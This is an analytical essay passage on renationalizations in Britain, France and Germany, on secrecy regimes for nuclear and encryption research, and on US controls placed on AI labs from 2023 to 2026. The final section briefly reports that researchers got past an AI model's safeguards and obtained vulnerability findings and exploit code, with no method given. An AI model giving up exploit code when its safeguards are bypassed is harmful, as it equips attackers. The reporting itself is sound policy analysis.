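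Profits help explain the order in which the state sold companies. Belot warned that the state would have to rescue some of them before it could find buyers. The bank BNP and Rhône-Poulenc, which each earned 2.2 billion francs in 1992, went on sale in the autumn of 1993. Crédit Lyonnais, which lost 1.8 billion francs in 1992, remained state-owned until 1999. But low profits cannot explain why Elf, which was very profitable, remained state-owned from 1988 to 1993.

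Elections best explain the main changes in policy, which followed the votes of 1981, 1986, 1988 and 1993, whatever the condition of the firms. This fits the view that a change in governing ideas can end many state controls at once, however long each has been in place. But the evidence comes from one country, where the same few politicians made most of the decisions. The changes were also uneven, because the left stopped the sales in 1988 but did not undo them. Renationalizing would have meant paying shareholders again, under the stricter standard the Constitutional Council had set in 1982.

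Nationalization has remained possible under that standard. The state regained full ownership of the electricity company EDF in 2023. In November 2025, deputies in the Assemblée nationale passed at first reading the *Proposition de loi visant à la nationalisation d'ArcelorMittal France* (2025), under which a commission would set the company's value. The steelmaker descends partly from Usinor-Sacilor, which was on the 1993 list.

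## Firms taken back into public ownership after privatization

When Labour came to power in Britain in 1997, it thought buying back the railway tracks would cost too much. By October 2026 the state controlled the tracks and ran ten of the fourteen English passenger operators that work under contract to the Department for Transport. It had not bought out any of the train companies, because it could wait for their contracts to end.

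### British Rail

The Railways Act 1993 broke up British Rail, the state railway, into about a hundred companies. Railtrack received the track, signals and stations, and the government sold the company's shares in May 1996 for about £1.9 billion. Three leasing companies received the trains. Private firms won 25 franchises to run passenger services, most for about seven years.

Railtrack lasted five years as a private company. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack had contracted out its maintenance and did not know how many other rails were cracked, so it imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions. The repairs and the compensation it owed to train companies ruined its finances. In October 2001 the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused it more money and had the High Court put it into administration,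 a form of insolvency. Shareholders eventually received about £2.50 for shares that had cost £3.80 at privatization and once traded above £17. Thousands of them sued the government and lost.

Network Rail, a new company without shareholders, bought Railtrack in 2002, and the government backed its debts. Ministers insisted that Network Rail was private, and official statisticians classified it that way until 2014, when new European accounting rules led them to move it, with about £34 billion of debt, into the public sector. An ownership dataset based on their classification would therefore date the tracks' return to public ownership twelve years after private shareholders lost them.

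Britain's train services returned to public control one by one. The state took over the London to Edinburgh line in 2009 after its operator stopped covering the losses, handed it to a new private operator in 2015, and took it back in 2018 because that operator had also promised more than it could pay. Northern, Southeastern and TransPennine Express followed between 2020 and 2023. In each case the state ran the service as the legal operator of last resort.

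When passenger numbers collapsed at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, the government took over the financial risk of the rail franchises and paid the private operators a fee to keep running trains. It never restored the old franchises. This part of the history looks most like a ratchet, although ministers had already ordered a review of franchising in 2018.

The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 made a public operator the normal choice when a contract ends. Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025) lists six operators that have since moved into public ownership under the act: South Western Railway, c2c, Greater Anglia, West Midlands Trains, Govia Thameslink Railway and Chiltern.

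The government could take over train services cheaply because the private operators' contracts were expiring. Suppose a franchise earns its owner £20 million a year. Buying it out would cost up to £100 million with five years left and up to £20 million with one year left. Once it expires, there is nothing to buy out. A train company also owns few assets, since it leases its trains and pays to use the track, and its staff can move to the new operator. In the earlier model, S, the cost of starting state control, falls every year until the contract ends. The 2024 act stopped ministers from renewing the contracts, so private operation ends when they expire.

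Leasing companies still own most of the trains and have paid shareholders more than £2.5 billion in dividends over the past decade, according to the Association of British Commuters' *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026). The government has promised only to consider public ownership when it orders new fleets, so replacing the leases could take decades.

The Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026) gives December 13, 2026, as the transfer date for Great Western Railway and March 7, 2027, for Avanti West Coast. The department expects to finish the transfers by the end of 2027. It plans to put track and trains under one public body, Great British Railways, with a planned headquarters in Derby. The Railways Bill that would create this body was before the House of Lords in mid-November 2026.

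Some supporters of public ownership oppose parts of that bill. In We Own It's *Read our letter to Heidi Alexander*, three campaign groups argue that it would effectively repeal the 2024 act. An amendment requires the parent company to be wholly public, but they say private investors could still own part of its subsidiaries. Campaigners have an incentive to read the bill pessimistically, but if they are right, a later government could bring in private owners without passing a new law.

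### Water in Paris and Berlin

Paris also waited for its contracts to expire. In 1985 the city gave two private companies, now Veolia and Suez, 25-year contracts to distribute water on either side of the Seine. When both contracts ended at the end of 2009, it handed the work to a public company, Eau de Paris. The city reported savings of about €35 million in the first year and cut the price of water by 8 percent in 2011. Those savings are weak evidence that the public company was more efficient, because a public company doesn't have to earn a profit for shareholders.

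Berlin had to pay to regain full ownership of its water company because it had sold shares rather than a contract to run the company for a fixed period. In 1999 the city sold 49.9 percent of the company to private investors for about €1.7 billion. The contracts promised the investors a return, and the city kept the terms secret. After prices rose, residents forced a referendum in February 2011, and 98 percent of those voting demanded that the contracts be published. The city bought out the energy company RWE in 2012 and Veolia in 2013 for about €1.2 billion in total. It borrowed the money and planned to repay the loans from the water company's profits.

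Berlin's voters had asked only for the privatization contracts to be published, but publication made the arrangement hard to defend. Snowden's leak had a similar effect on the bulk collection of phone records.

### EDF and Uniper

The French state only partly privatized the electricity company EDF. It had nationalized the company in 1946 and sold about 15 percent of it, starting in 2005. In 2022 EDF lost €17.9 billion. Corrosion had shut many of its reactors just as electricity prices soared, so it had to buy expensive power. The government also made it sell more of its own output cheaply to rivals. The state bought out the other shareholders for about €9.7 billion, completing the purchase in June 2023. It paid €12 a share, compared with the €32 that individual investors had paid in 2005.

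The French government wanted full ownership of EDF partly because it planned new reactors that would take decades to build and pay for. A 2024 law was meant to keep EDF state-owned, so selling it again would probably require another law.

Germany took over the gas company Uniper in a much more sudden emergency. Uniper had promised customers gas at fixed prices and bought much of it from Russia. When Russia cut deliveries in 2022, Uniper had to replace the missing gas at many times the old price. For example, if it had contracted to sell gas for €30 a unit and now paid €150, it lost €120 on each unit. Uniper lost €19 billion that year. In December the German state took about 99 percent of the company, paying €1.70 a share to Fortum, the Finnish group that had owned most of Uniper.

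Uniper had only an indirect history of public ownership. It split off from E.ON, which was formed in 2000 when two formerly state-owned industrial groups merged. Its takeover is therefore a renationalization only under a broad definition that includes firms with state-owned predecessors; otherwise it is a first takeover.

The European Commission approved Uniper's rescue on the condition that Germany reduce its stake to 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028. Gas prices fell and Uniper made a profit of more than €6 billion in 2023, but the state still held just over 99 percent at the end of 2025. By then, the company had repaid about €2.6 billion of aid. The deadline resembles a sunset clause, except that state ownership does not lapse by itself. Germany has to find buyers, and bidders will know that it must sell.

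### British steel

Steel has moved between public and private ownership more often than any other major British industry. The table covers the industry's main companies until 1988 and then the steelworks at Scunthorpe, in northern England.

| Period | Owner | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1953 | State | A Conservative government began selling the companies |
| 1953–1967 | Mostly private | A Labour government nationalized the 14 largest |
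| 1967–1988 | State | A Conservative government sold British Steel |
| 1988–2016 | British Steel, then Corus, then Tata | Tata sold Scunthorpe for £1 |
| 2016–2019 | Greybull Capital | The company became insolvent |
| 2020–2026 | Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker | The state nationalized it |
| July 2026 onward | State | – |

Britain's Labour government took over the steel industry in February 1951 and lost power that October. The state had bought the companies' shares but left the companies intact, which made them easy to separate again, as with the French groups in 1986. Labour's promise to renationalize the companies made investors nervous, so the sales took years, and one large company, Richard Thomas and Baldwins, never found a buyer. A public board kept some power over prices and investment.

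The second nationalization went further than the first. It merged the 14 companies, which together made about 90 percent of the country's steel, into the British Steel Corporation, so they could no longer be returned one at a time. The corporation lost about £1.8 billion in 1979–80, and its workforce fell from roughly 268,000 in 1967 to just over 50,000 by 1988. The government then sold it as one profitable company for £2.5 billion, after taxpayers had paid for the losses and closures.

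The later private owners bought and gave up the Scunthorpe works for commercial reasons. Tata, an Indian group, acquired Corus in 2007 and wanted to get rid of Scunthorpe by 2016. When Greybull's company failed in May 2019, a government official ran the works with public money. This emergency state control ended in less than ten months because a buyer, Jingye, took over the works in March 2020.

In 2025 Jingye, the owner of British Steel, said it was considering closing Scunthorpe's two blast furnaces, the last in Britain that make steel from raw materials. Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, and passed a law with no expiry date that let ministers direct British Steel's operations while Jingye kept ownership.

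The government then went from operating the company to owning it, the opposite of what happened with the American railroads. The railroad companies wanted their lines back, whereas Jingye wanted payment. It also made little sense for the government to keep funding a company that someone else owned. In May 2026, Business Secretary Peter Kyle wrote that the two sides could not agree on terms that would use public money responsibly (Beyond The Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State*, 2026).

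The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on July 15, and the government took ownership of British Steel the next day. The government said it was protecting thousands of jobs and the supply of steel for construction and defense (Kirka, 2026, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*). The act does not name British Steel, and ministers can use it to take over other steel companies if they judge that the public interest requires it.

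This power expires after two years unless ministers extend it, according to AJ Bell's *Legislation to nationalise steel in UK clears House of Lords*. Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026) records that each extension needs Parliament's approval and can last only two years. MPs had earlier rejected a ban on extensions by 266 votes to 81, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026) reports. If the power lapses, ministers can no longer use it to seize another steelmaker, but they still own British Steel.

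David Hunt, a Conservative in the House of Lords, warned that temporary ownership could "default into an expensive and permanent arrangement." The costs give some support to his warning. British Steel was using £1.3 million of public money a day in September 2026, or about £475 million a year, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). The committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, found that the business was structurally unprofitable and that the government had no credible plan to change this.

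An independent valuer has yet to decide what compensation, if any, Jingye will receive for British Steel. Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion. It called the compensation on offer "virtually zero" and began consultations under an investment treaty, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), a report of the company's statement in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In late August, Jingye was still demanding payment for all its losses.

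The government has since moved toward a second purchase. Speciality Steel UK, which makes steel for aircraft and weapons in Yorkshire and the West Midlands, went into liquidation in August 2025. Ministers preferred a private buyer but rejected the leading bidder, and in September 2026 they announced that the government would work toward buying the company. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Government moves to acquire Speciality Steel UK* (2026) says the purchase would still allow private investment later.

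### Why governments took firms back

| Case | Main reason | What the owners received | Exit from state ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railtrack, 2001–2002 | Financial failure | About £2.50 a share | None planned |
| Paris water, 2010 | Expired contracts | No buyout | None planned |
| Berlin water, 2012–2013 | Anger over prices and secrecy | €1.2 billion | None planned |
| Uniper, 2022 | Price shock | €1.70 a share | Most of the stake by the end of 2028 |
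| EDF, 2023 | Reactor faults, price shock and new reactors | €12 a share | Restricted by law |
| English train operators, from 2025 | Expired contracts | No buyout | None planned |
| British Steel, 2026 | Threatened closure and security | Undecided | No date set |

The reason for a takeover affects how hard it will be to undo. A price shock can pass and leave a firm that investors want, as it did at Uniper. A firm that fails because its business loses money is harder to sell. When the state takes over because a contract has expired, there may be no emergency, and a government that changed its mind could award a new contract, although in England it would first have to change the law.

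Security is the most open-ended reason for a takeover, because a country always needs some steel or electricity, but it seldom explains one by itself. British ministers knew in 2020 that the Scunthorpe steelworks mattered for defense, yet they let a Chinese company buy it. Security explains why they later refused to let the plant fail, but they acted only when its furnaces were about to close.

### What lists of returned services leave out

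The best-known counts of services returned to public ownership come from the Transnational Institute, a research and campaign group in Amsterdam that favors public ownership. With trade unions, academics and local activists, it counted 235 returns of water services between 2000 and 2015. A 2017 count covering more kinds of service reached 835 cases, and one in 2020 reached 1,408. Because the researchers added sectors, recruited more contributors and widened the definition, the growth does not measure how fast services were returning. About a third of the 2020 cases were new public services that had never been private.

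Lists of services taken back from private firms include buyouts, canceled contracts and contracts that a council chose not to renew. A small town taking back its school meals counts as much as Paris taking back its water. The lists are good evidence that returns happen in many countries and services, but they cannot show how likely a return is, because they leave out services that stayed private and public ones that were sold.

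Suppose 300 of a country's 1,000 towns have private water companies. Over ten years, 30 of those towns return to public operation and 50 other towns privatize. The number of private services would rise to 320, and nine in ten of the original 300 would still be private, but a list of the returns alone would look like a movement toward public operation.

Surveys that track both privatization and its reversal in the same places avoid this problem. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared American local governments in 2002 and 2007 and found that they brought services back in-house about as often as they newly contracted them out. Most services did not move. Many of the large British privatizations also lasted. BT, British Airways, British Gas's successors and England's regional water companies all stayed private for at least 35 years. The table above has the same bias as the lists, since it includes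 only cases that returned to public ownership.

### Ratchet or cycle

In a cycle, private ownership would regularly cause nationalization, and state ownership would regularly cause privatization. Steel comes closest, but its periods in the public or private sector lasted about 2, 14, 21 and 38 years. Elections ended the first three, and the fourth ended when an owner threatened to close the plant. Railway franchising had a more regular weakness, because companies won contracts by promising too much, but that explains only some of the returns to the public sector.

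The ratchet theory, that state control only ever shrinks part of the way back, also falls short as a general account. Steel spent 38 years in private hands, and most of the other British privatizations lasted. Many of the returns to public ownership also happened without an emergency. The takeovers of Uniper and British Steel did begin in emergencies, but they are too recent to show whether state control will last.

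Uniper is the easier of the two to sell because it is profitable and Germany has agreed to a deadline. The emergency was over by the end of 2023, so it will be hard to blame if Germany misses that deadline without a collapse in the market.

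## What nuclear and cryptographic secrecy suggests about classifying AI research

Germany can end its ownership of Uniper by selling its shares, but selling a firm does not end secrecy rules, because they bind people regardless of who owns the firm they work for. Private companies took over most of the American nuclear business between 1954 and 1998, but the secrecy rule Congress wrote in 1946 is still in force.

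### Private plants and secret knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it. It also created Restricted Data, a category of secret information that covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it. Only the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project, could remove information from the category.

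An early draft made free dissemination the main principle. Senators grew more cautious after revelations in early 1946 of Soviet spying and retitled the section "Control of Information," according to Richard Hewlett's history in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980).

Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, and control continues by default because the secrecy has no end date. Other national security information is classified only if an official decides to classify it, and most historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency has an exemption.

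Private ownership returned in steps. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under license and see some Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. Congress let them own nuclear fuel in 1964. In 1998 the government sold its uranium enrichment business to private shareholders as USEC Inc. However, the company only leased its plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and was due to return it to the Energy Department in 2013, Power Magazine reported.

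The secret category did shrink. By August 1948 the Commission had opened mathematics, instruments and most basic science that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. But it did this topic by topic, and the 1954 act left the definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged.

### How the rules came to cover private research

In the 1950s nearly everyone who produced Restricted Data worked for the government or under an agreement with it. This changed in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate out the kind used in weapons and most reactors. A centrifuge plant can be small and easy to hide. The Commission had just paid for a test of how hard the machines were to build. Starting from a Soviet design, a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people had a set of linked centrifuges working within 15 months, according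 to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

The Commission could not simply refuse the companies, because firms in Western Europe were already working on centrifuges. In April 1961 it applied its security rules to companies in the field whether or not they wanted government data. Its staff later drafted a regulation that explicitly claimed authority over Restricted Data from purely private work. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had meant to grant such sweeping power, and the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights. After five years of redrafting, the Commission shelved the regulation in January 1969.

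The Commission controlled private research anyway. Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted it about using lasers to set off small fusion reactions, research that could have helped weapon designers. The Commission resorted to contracts that paid a company nothing but bound it to secrecy. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with its regulator had little reason to test the law.

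In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* tested whether the government could treat private ideas as secret from birth, when it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. The government argued that even public facts could become secret once someone had brought them together. It did not argue that Morland had seen classified documents. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March, finding that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available. After a newspaper printed a letter with similar information in September, the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government had this power over private ideas, and Congress left the law as it was.

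The Energy Department inherited the Commission's secrecy powers and used this one on a private invention in June 2001. Australian scientists had developed the invention, a laser process for enriching uranium known as SILEX, and USEC had acquired rights to it. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department classified the process and that the owners would not contest the decision. A 1998 regulation let only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy classify private information, which may help explain why such cases are rare. The department's head of classification knew of at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology, according to a correction by the Federation of American Scientists.

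In 2012 federal regulators licensed General Electric and Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, which allowed a private company to own and run the plant and sell its product while the process remained secret. Global Laser Enrichment (2021), which continued developing the technology, was still withholding documents from the public under the Atomic Energy Act twenty years after the decision to classify the process.

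### Fusion and encryption

The United States and Britain declassified most of their research on controlled fusion in 1958, at a conference in Geneva. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had described his country's work in a lecture in England two years earlier. By 1958 fusion power looked much harder than its backers had hoped and had little immediate military use, so each country had more to gain from the others' results than from hiding its own. The declassified research was on using magnetic fields to hold hot gas. The laser method that KMS later explored was closer to weapon design, and much of it stayed secret until the 1990s.

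Encryption rules changed for more commercial reasons. Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. American companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all, and in 1995 a French researcher found the key to an encrypted message in eight days on borrowed computers. Foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. President Clinton moved most encryption to a more lenient licensing system at the end of 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing of encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export most mass-market products after a technical review.

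The change in encryption rules is a weaker precedent for reopening classified research than it may seem. Researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s, and Americans could already use strong encryption at home. The change let companies sell a technology abroad that was already public, and those companies could count the sales they had been losing.

### Secrecy orders, costs and backlogs

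The United States can also keep a private invention secret through the patent system. The Patent Office sends sensitive applications to defense agencies, and if an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not describe the invention. The list of topics that trigger a review is classified (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). A 1971 version that later became public included inflatable boats and solar generators.

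Congress made this wartime power permanent in 1951. It also let orders last until six months after the end of the emergency Truman declared in 1950, which was March 1979. Since then, each order has needed renewal every year. There are more orders now than in the 1960s and 1970s, when the number varied between 4,100 and 5,100, even though annual renewal should have made secrecy easier to end. The recent figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

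| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Over these five years, agencies imposed about eight orders for every one they lifted. The total has since reached 6,543, according to the patent-law video *Your patent sucks*. Only 76 of the 674 new orders in the table applied to private inventors, and the rest mostly covered work the government did or paid for. Still, the yearly renewal seems to be a routine step that hardly changes how long a control lasts.

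The full cost of secrecy is uncertain. The government spent more than $18.3 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, almost double the 2009 figure, and contractors spent another $1.5 billion, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). Later data are too erratic to extend the series. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not establish whether spending or accounting had changed.

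In fiscal 2024, the highest panel for declassification appeals decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a decision and received 34 new ones. That reduced the backlog by 24, and about 1,200 appeals were waiting. At that rate, the panel would need about 50 years to clear them. One of the 14 appeals it decided had a 2014 case number and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

Prominent records can also stay classified for decades. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, wanted the public to see its records. More than two decades later, its 7,000-word summary of the president's intelligence briefings was still classified, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). AI may help reviewers handle the volume of records, and by June 2024 the State Department had used it in a review of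 450,000 diplomatic cables. But a person must still take responsibility for releasing a record.

### What would happen to a classified AI method

AI research has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government must ordinarily own or control information before it can classify it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains. An emergency takeover of an AI lab could give it that control. Some knowledge about private models may become secret even without a takeover, because a June 2026 executive order provides for classified testing.

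Suppose the government runs a lab for two years, classifies a new training method, and then returns the company to its owners. An official must then decide whether the lab may publish the method. If the official refuses, a successor can still release it later, but nobody can recall it once other people have copies. Waiting therefore looks sensible when the danger is unclear, and the same reasoning will apply next year.

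The official's incentives add to the delay. If publication would bring the public a benefit of 5 and a 2 percent chance of a harm of 100, the expected harm is 2, so publication is worthwhile. But an official who would be blamed for the harm and get no credit for the benefit will refuse. The appeals panel's decisions are consistent with this. People can normally appeal to the panel only after an agency has refused them twice, yet of the 33 documents it reviewed in fiscal 2024, the panel released 20 in full and 6 in part. Those who appeal probably pick their strongest cases, so the share of all secret documents that officials could safely release may be much lower.

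Secrets also spread into other material. In 1998 Congress made agencies check old records page by page for Restricted Data unless a set of files was highly unlikely to contain any. The Air Force had a similar problem in 1970 with 27,000 pounds of classified scrap tiles that absorbed radar. The tiles had to go into a blast furnace, but the furnace would have become classified too, because the molten metal would have stuck to its walls and kept some of its secret properties.

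A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, are harder to redact than a document, because training spreads the influence of a method or a dataset across all of them. If officials thought the weights could reveal a classified method, they would have to release the whole model, withhold it, or have the lab train another one without that method. Secret code is easier to remove, but only if engineers kept it separate from the start, which they might not do during an emergency.

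Classification would also separate the researchers. Only staff with security clearances could work on the classified method, and many researchers at American AI labs are foreign citizens, who usually cannot get clearances. Uncleared researchers would move to other projects or employers. After a few years the cleared group would have its own tools and habits, and few people outside it could judge whether its secrets still mattered. Ending the control would become harder each year, much as in Pierson's account of path dependence.

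Outsiders could do little to force disclosure, because a request for records has to describe them. Even people who know roughly what to ask for face obstacles, including at the Energy Department, which keeps nuclear secrets. In 2025 the department gave the National Security Archive three business days to clarify a request that had matched 92,823 pages, according to the archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026). Although the secrecy itself has no expiry date, NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* reported that the department had also announced it would close requests from before October 2024 unless the people who had filed them asked to keep them open.

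The lab's owners would know what had been classified, and they might press for its release as the railroad owners pressed for the return of their lines. But owners can also benefit from secrecy. The owners of SILEX did not fight classification, and when the nuclear industry commented on the draft rule for private research in 1964, one of its main worries was that the Commission would let trade secrets reach competitors. If an AI lab's method were classified, the government would help keep it from rivals. This would harm other labs, academics and customers, most of whom would not know about it.

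### Rivals and departing staff

A common reply is that AI secrets do not last long enough for any of this to matter. Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a broad capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and put the gap at about 2 to 3.5 months in mid-2026.

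The lag seems to be somewhat longer in cybersecurity, where governments have an obvious reason to want secrecy. In July the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily.

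Uren (2026) used figures like these to argue, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos model would achieve little. The argument is persuasive for a capability that already exists in a model anyone can download, but less certain for a research method. The estimates compare released models, so they leave out the months in which a lab uses a discovery internally. Developers of open models also learn from published papers and from the behavior of closed models. Classification would cut off some of that help, so open models could fall further behind.

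Departing staff can also take secrets with them. The Soviet centrifuge design reached the United States through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it as a prisoner and rebuilt it from memory. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. According to the National Security Archive, the American effort to get allies to classify the centrifuge leaked to the *New York Times* in October 1960, and the leak made the technology better known around the world.

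All this may make a secret useless, but it does not legally end the secrecy. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that classified information does not enter the public domain merely because someone has leaked it. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain went on to run centrifuges on an industrial scale, yet the United States still classifies much of the technology. Even official declassification may not lift every restriction. The Air Force declassified its radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975.

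Cryptography has the clearest example. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method independently in 1977, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997, so the people who knew of it were bound to secrecy for twenty-four years, about twenty of them after the secrecy had stopped protecting anything.

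For AI, secrecy could be useful for an even smaller share of the time that research stays classified. If rivals match a classified method in six months and the method stays classified for the usual 25 years, secrecy keeps it from them for 2 percent of that period.

Rediscovery can help end secrecy when someone can use it as an argument. Software companies could point to foreign encryption products and the sales they were losing to them. With centrifuges, officials could reasonably reply that the technology was still worth keeping from weaker states, since a West German plant did not give anyone else a centrifuge. That reply is weaker for a downloadable model, which becomes available to everyone at once. But matching a lab's results does not reveal how the lab got them, so an official could still insist that the original method was secret. The owners of a lab returned from state control might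 then be unable to explain the method to their own uncleared engineers, even if competitors abroad had already published something just as good.

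## What happened to government controls on AI labs from 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the US government had not taken over any AI lab. It had put several lesser controls on labs since 2023, and four of those controls had already ended.

### A reporting duty and an export rule

President Biden created the first of these controls in an executive order of October 30, 2023. He used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model had needed by then. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how it performed in safety tests. This requirement did not let the government control what companies trained or released.

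President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had not finished a rule requiring quarterly reports. Nothing had happened in the meantime to make large models look safer, so the revocation supports the view that controls end when governing ideas change, whether or not the original worry has passed.

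The Defense Production Act outlasted the order, so a later president could impose the same duty again for as long as Congress keeps the act in force. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023 to test models, also survived. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a larger role in later disputes.

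Five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a much broader control, the AI diffusion rule, under the permanent export control law of 2018. Companies would have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exemptions for 18 allies and caps for most other countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, which earlier American export controls had not specifically covered. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

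The rule's quick end is weak evidence of how hard it is to remove an established control, because companies had not yet reorganized their business around the rule. Chipmakers such as Nvidia had opposed it from the start. Older restrictions on selling chips to China and the department's general power over exports stayed in place. Thirteen months later, the department used that power against two models from a single company.

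### Eighteen days of export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was for general use. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement applied inside the United States as well, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology as an export.

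The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). In the earlier model, S, the burden of starting a control, was therefore close to zero.

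The evidence behind the letter is in dispute. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, attackers could get everything the controls withheld by using other models.

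Anthropic has given a detailed account of the evidence, but it had an obvious interest in playing down the report. A bypass that exposes only minor abilities may also be a sign that worse bypasses exist, though Anthropic said nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. Kessler said the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

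The department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day.

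When customers regained access, the product had a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also accepted continuing obligations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company failed to keep its commitments.

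Anthropic's own list goes further, with a promise to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security and to assign staff to work beside them. The company also said it would share new safeguards for testing, show the government its threat reports before publication, reserve computing power for government research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

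The formal controls were nearly all gone after 18 days, but the commitments that remain cover more models than the controls did. The June 12 letter applied to two models, while the commitments apply to models that Anthropic has not yet built. The controls did not cause all of these commitments, since the company had worked with government testers for almost two years and described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It would probably have agreed to some of the new proposals without the controls, though perhaps later.

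### Voluntary access before release

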